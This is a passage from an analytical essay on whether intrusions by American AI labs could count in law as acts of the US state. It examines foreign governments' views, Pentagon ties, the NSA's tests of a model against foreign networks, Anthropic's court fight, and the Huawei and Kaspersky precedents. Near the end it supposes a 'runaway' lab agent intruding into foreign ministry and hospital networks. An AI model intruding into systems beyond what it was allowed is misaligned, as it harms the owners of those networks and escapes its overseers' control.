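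Calling a company a legitimate target is different from attributing its conduct to the state. Under the usual rule in the law of war, a building becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action, for example through its use, and if destroying it would give a definite military advantage. A private data centre that runs targeting software for an army could meet that test even though its owner is not part of the state. A data centre that only stores bank records and runs chatbots normally would not, even if its loss would hurt the stock market. The March statement alleged a military use, but Rezaei's threat mostly described economic damage, which is a poor legal justification for an attack.

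Iran's statements are therefore good evidence that a rival treats American companies as targets, but weak evidence that the United States directs those companies. The United States had been bombing Iran when it made these statements, and other governments are unlikely to adopt the same view in peacetime.

### Russia, Europe and Australia

In 2023 Russia officially accused Apple, a phone maker rather than an AI lab, of acting at the US government's direction by helping the NSA infect iPhones. Russia would probably make a similar accusation against a US AI lab if the lab's agent was found on a Russian server, with or without publishing proof.

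European officials worry more that the US government could compel American companies to cooperate. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked a senior lawyer for Microsoft in France whether he could guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data from the company without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, though he added that it had never happened. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court itself.

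Private buyers have the same concern. IDC's *Three forces reshaping European cybersecurity buying decisions in 2026* lists foreign authorities' requests for data among the top three reasons European customers gave for choosing a cloud service under local control. The survey covers companies' motives, not governments' policies, and is about cloud storage in general. But a European ministry that buys an AI model from an American lab faces the same problem, because its staff will enter confidential information into the model.

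These Europeans described American companies as suppliers that might have to obey a foreign government, which is a reason to keep data elsewhere or build a European alternative. None of them accused an American company of breaking into anything.

Australia has a broader worry about depending on foreign companies. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, two months before he learned about the Medicare intrusion, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned against "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". He argued that a country that always depends on someone else will always be vulnerable (Albanese 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*). He did not mention American agencies, and he invited the leading AI companies to invest in Australia. His use of "monopolies" suggests that he feared the companies' own power more than Washington's, which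 fits how his government later treated OpenAI.

### What a foreign analyst would see

A foreign intelligence analyst would probably start with contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. These agreements show that the labs supply the US military, but they are small compared with the labs' other revenue, so they are weak evidence that any of the four depends on it.

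The NSA's use of Mythos would interest the analyst more. Current and former officials described tests of the model's ability to hack into well-protected foreign networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). If the NSA breaks into a network with Mythos, the intrusion is an act of the US government and Anthropic is only the supplier. But a victim who recognised the model's methods on a hacked server might not be able to tell whether the NSA, Anthropic or another customer had run it. Close supply relationships therefore make technical attribution harder and give foreign governments a reason to suspect the state whenever they detect the model.

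Early access ties the labs to the government before a model reaches the public. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A foreign analyst may find the request more worrying than any law, because it suggests that officials can get what they want by asking. But a company's willingness to delay a product, which is lawful and fairly inexpensive, does not show that it would break into a foreign server if asked. An intrusion could expose its staff to prosecution and drive away customers in many countries.

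The clearest case of the US government compelling an AI lab came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October analysis on Lawfare said the order and the controls together amounted to a de facto licensing system. The withdrawal showed other governments that Washington can cut off a leading American model at short notice, including for hospitals and banks in allied countries.

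A government's power to stop a company from doing something does not imply that it could make the company carry out an operation it objected to. An analyst would have to look for a separate power to order a break-in, and neither an export control nor an early look at a model provides one.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption. Britain's cyber defence agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was genuine and concerned algorithms in current use.

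The companies could have had an innocent reason for telling the US government first. Companies normally report a dangerous flaw privately before announcing it, since a public announcement would also inform criminals, and the US government has the experts and the authority to get American networks repaired. But governments in Beijing, Brasília and perhaps Berlin also protect their secrets with widely used algorithms, and they would like to know how long Washington had known about the weaknesses and whether the NSA used that time to read their traffic. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Foreign governments have to take that on trust from two American companies and the NSA, whose job includes breaking codes.

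The episode supports the claim that the labs supply the state, in this case with knowledge that is very valuable to an intelligence service. It does not show that anyone in government asked for the research. If the NSA exploited the weaknesses, that would be its own act.

The analyst would also have to explain Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

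The dispute led the Air Force in mid-July to tell its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk their business with the Pentagon, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *US AI arms race* (2026). About a month later, it told them they could ignore the instruction for now. Senior NSA officials were among those pressing to keep the company, arguing that without Mythos they would have much more trouble finding flaws in the Pentagon's own systems.

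This dispute is strong evidence against the claim that the state directs Anthropic. According to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The US government told a court, in effect, that it did not control Anthropic and was worried about it. The dispute is unlikely to have been staged, because the company risked a large part of its American business and the Pentagon risked losing a tool that its own spies wanted to keep.

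The refusal is less reassuring to foreigners than it might seem, because Anthropic objected to the mass surveillance of Americans, and neither of the two uses it refused covers spying on foreign governments. While the company was fighting the Pentagon in court, the NSA was testing its model against foreign networks. A Chinese analyst could accept that Anthropic acts on principle and can defend itself in court, and still conclude that neither protects China.

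Anthropic's independence doesn't prove anything about the other American labs. OpenAI has had no comparable public fight with the Pentagon, and Google, unlike Anthropic, was on the Iranian list. The labs have different customers and disputes, so evidence about one shouldn't settle a question about another's intrusion.

### From a power to compel to an act of state

There is better evidence that Washington can compel the labs than that it directs them, so a foreign government may be tempted to infer direction from the power to compel. It would argue, roughly, that a company is under a state's control if the state can compel it, and that a state is responsible for the conduct of those under its control. Since the United States can compel an American lab, an intrusion by the lab would then be an act of the United States.

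The argument fails at the second step. The test under Article 8 is whether the state exercised control over the conduct, and having the power to control it is not enough if the state never used that power. US funding gave Washington a great deal of power over the contras, but their abuses still did not count as American acts.

Every functioning government can compel its companies. If that power were enough to make a company's intrusion an act of its home state, every company's intrusion would be one. The International Law Commission rejected that rule.

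American treatment of two foreign companies is a good test, because the United States had the same suspicions about them that other governments now have about its AI labs. The first is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment. In 2012 the US House intelligence committee concluded that Huawei "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence" and encouraged American networks to buy elsewhere. China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, strengthened this suspicion. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment.

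The second is Kaspersky, the Russian security company. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove its software. The department cited some Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence and Russian laws that let the intelligence services compel the company to help. It said it was worried that Russia might exploit the software "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky". In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of the software in the United States.

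In both cases the American government reasoned that the company's home state could compel it to cooperate, and concluded that American agencies should not buy its products. The government did not have to show that Huawei or Kaspersky had broken into a particular network, or that Beijing or Moscow had told them to. The wording about Kaspersky even covers the possibility that the company was innocent and Russian spies used its software anyway. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld Congress's own ban on Kaspersky on the ground that it protected government networks and was not a punishment.

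It is reasonable to require much less evidence for rejecting a supplier than for attributing an intrusion to a state. A buyer has to decide what to install without knowing what orders a foreign government will give later, and if its suspicion is wrong, the supplier loses a sale. A government that attributes an intrusion is deciding what has already happened, and if it takes countermeasures against an innocent state, it breaks the law itself.

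Britain's experience with Huawei shows that a government can treat a foreign company as a security risk without having to decide that the company's conduct was an act of its home state. British officials had examined Huawei's code for years at a special centre. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in the software, but the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The next year Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, largely because American sanctions had made the company's supply of chips uncertain.

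According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2014, the NSA broke into Huawei's servers, partly to look for links between the company and the Chinese military. American officials are therefore poorly placed to complain if a foreign service breaks into Anthropic to find out whether it is an instrument of the US government. Such a break-in would not prove that the foreign government had already decided it was.

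By the standard the United States applied to Huawei, a Chinese or European ministry can reasonably refuse to use Claude because Washington might compel Anthropic. It would be going further than the United States did if, on the same evidence, it declared a runaway Anthropic agent to be an American operation.

Both governments have trouble applying this evenly. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as calling the order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security" and saying that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate. OpenAI or Microsoft would make roughly the same defense in Beijing. American agencies were more careful in their advisory on model copying, where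 they wrote that the Chinese companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Newsday's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Proof of that awareness would help to show that China had neglected to stop the copying, but it would not make the copying China's act.

American officials would object that the American and Chinese systems differ. China's law places a general duty on every organisation, and Chinese companies do not take the army to court over how it may use their products. Apple fought the FBI in 2016, and Anthropic has been fighting the Pentagon. The difference is real, and it makes an American company's claim to have refused an order more credible than a Chinese company's. But it matters less to foreigners than to Americans, because the American rules on collecting foreigners' communications from American companies do not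 require a warrant for each person, and the companies are often forbidden to tell anyone what they have handed over. A foreign government also cannot count on a lab to refuse.

Secrecy gives no reason to think that Washington ordered this particular intrusion, though it is the best argument for inferring that Washington directed a lab from the fact that it could compel one. An order to break into a foreign ministry would be classified, so the absence of a leaked order proves little, but the same is true for every company in every country with a secret service.

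Suppose analysts in state B think there is a one in ten chance that state A's government ordered a lab's intrusion. They then learn that A's law lets its agencies give companies secret orders. The law would exist whether or not A gave this order, so their estimate should stay at one in ten, unless they made it without knowing how A works. Now suppose they learn something about the intrusion itself. The stolen files reached a ministry in A within a day, which the analysts consider nine times as likely if A ordered the intrusion as if it did not. The odds rise from one-to-nine to even, so the chance that A ordered it becomes one in two, which is still short of proof.

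State A's power to compel a company has some legal weight when the injured state complains that A failed to act. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide depends partly on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. The reasoning fits due diligence generally, since a state can hardly be at fault for not doing what it could not do. If a lab's agent is inside a hospital's network in B, and B's government asks the United States for help, American officials will not be able to say that they have no way to make an AI company stop, because they made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The United States could still deny that it has a binding duty to intervene, but it would have to admit that it could have ended the intrusion.
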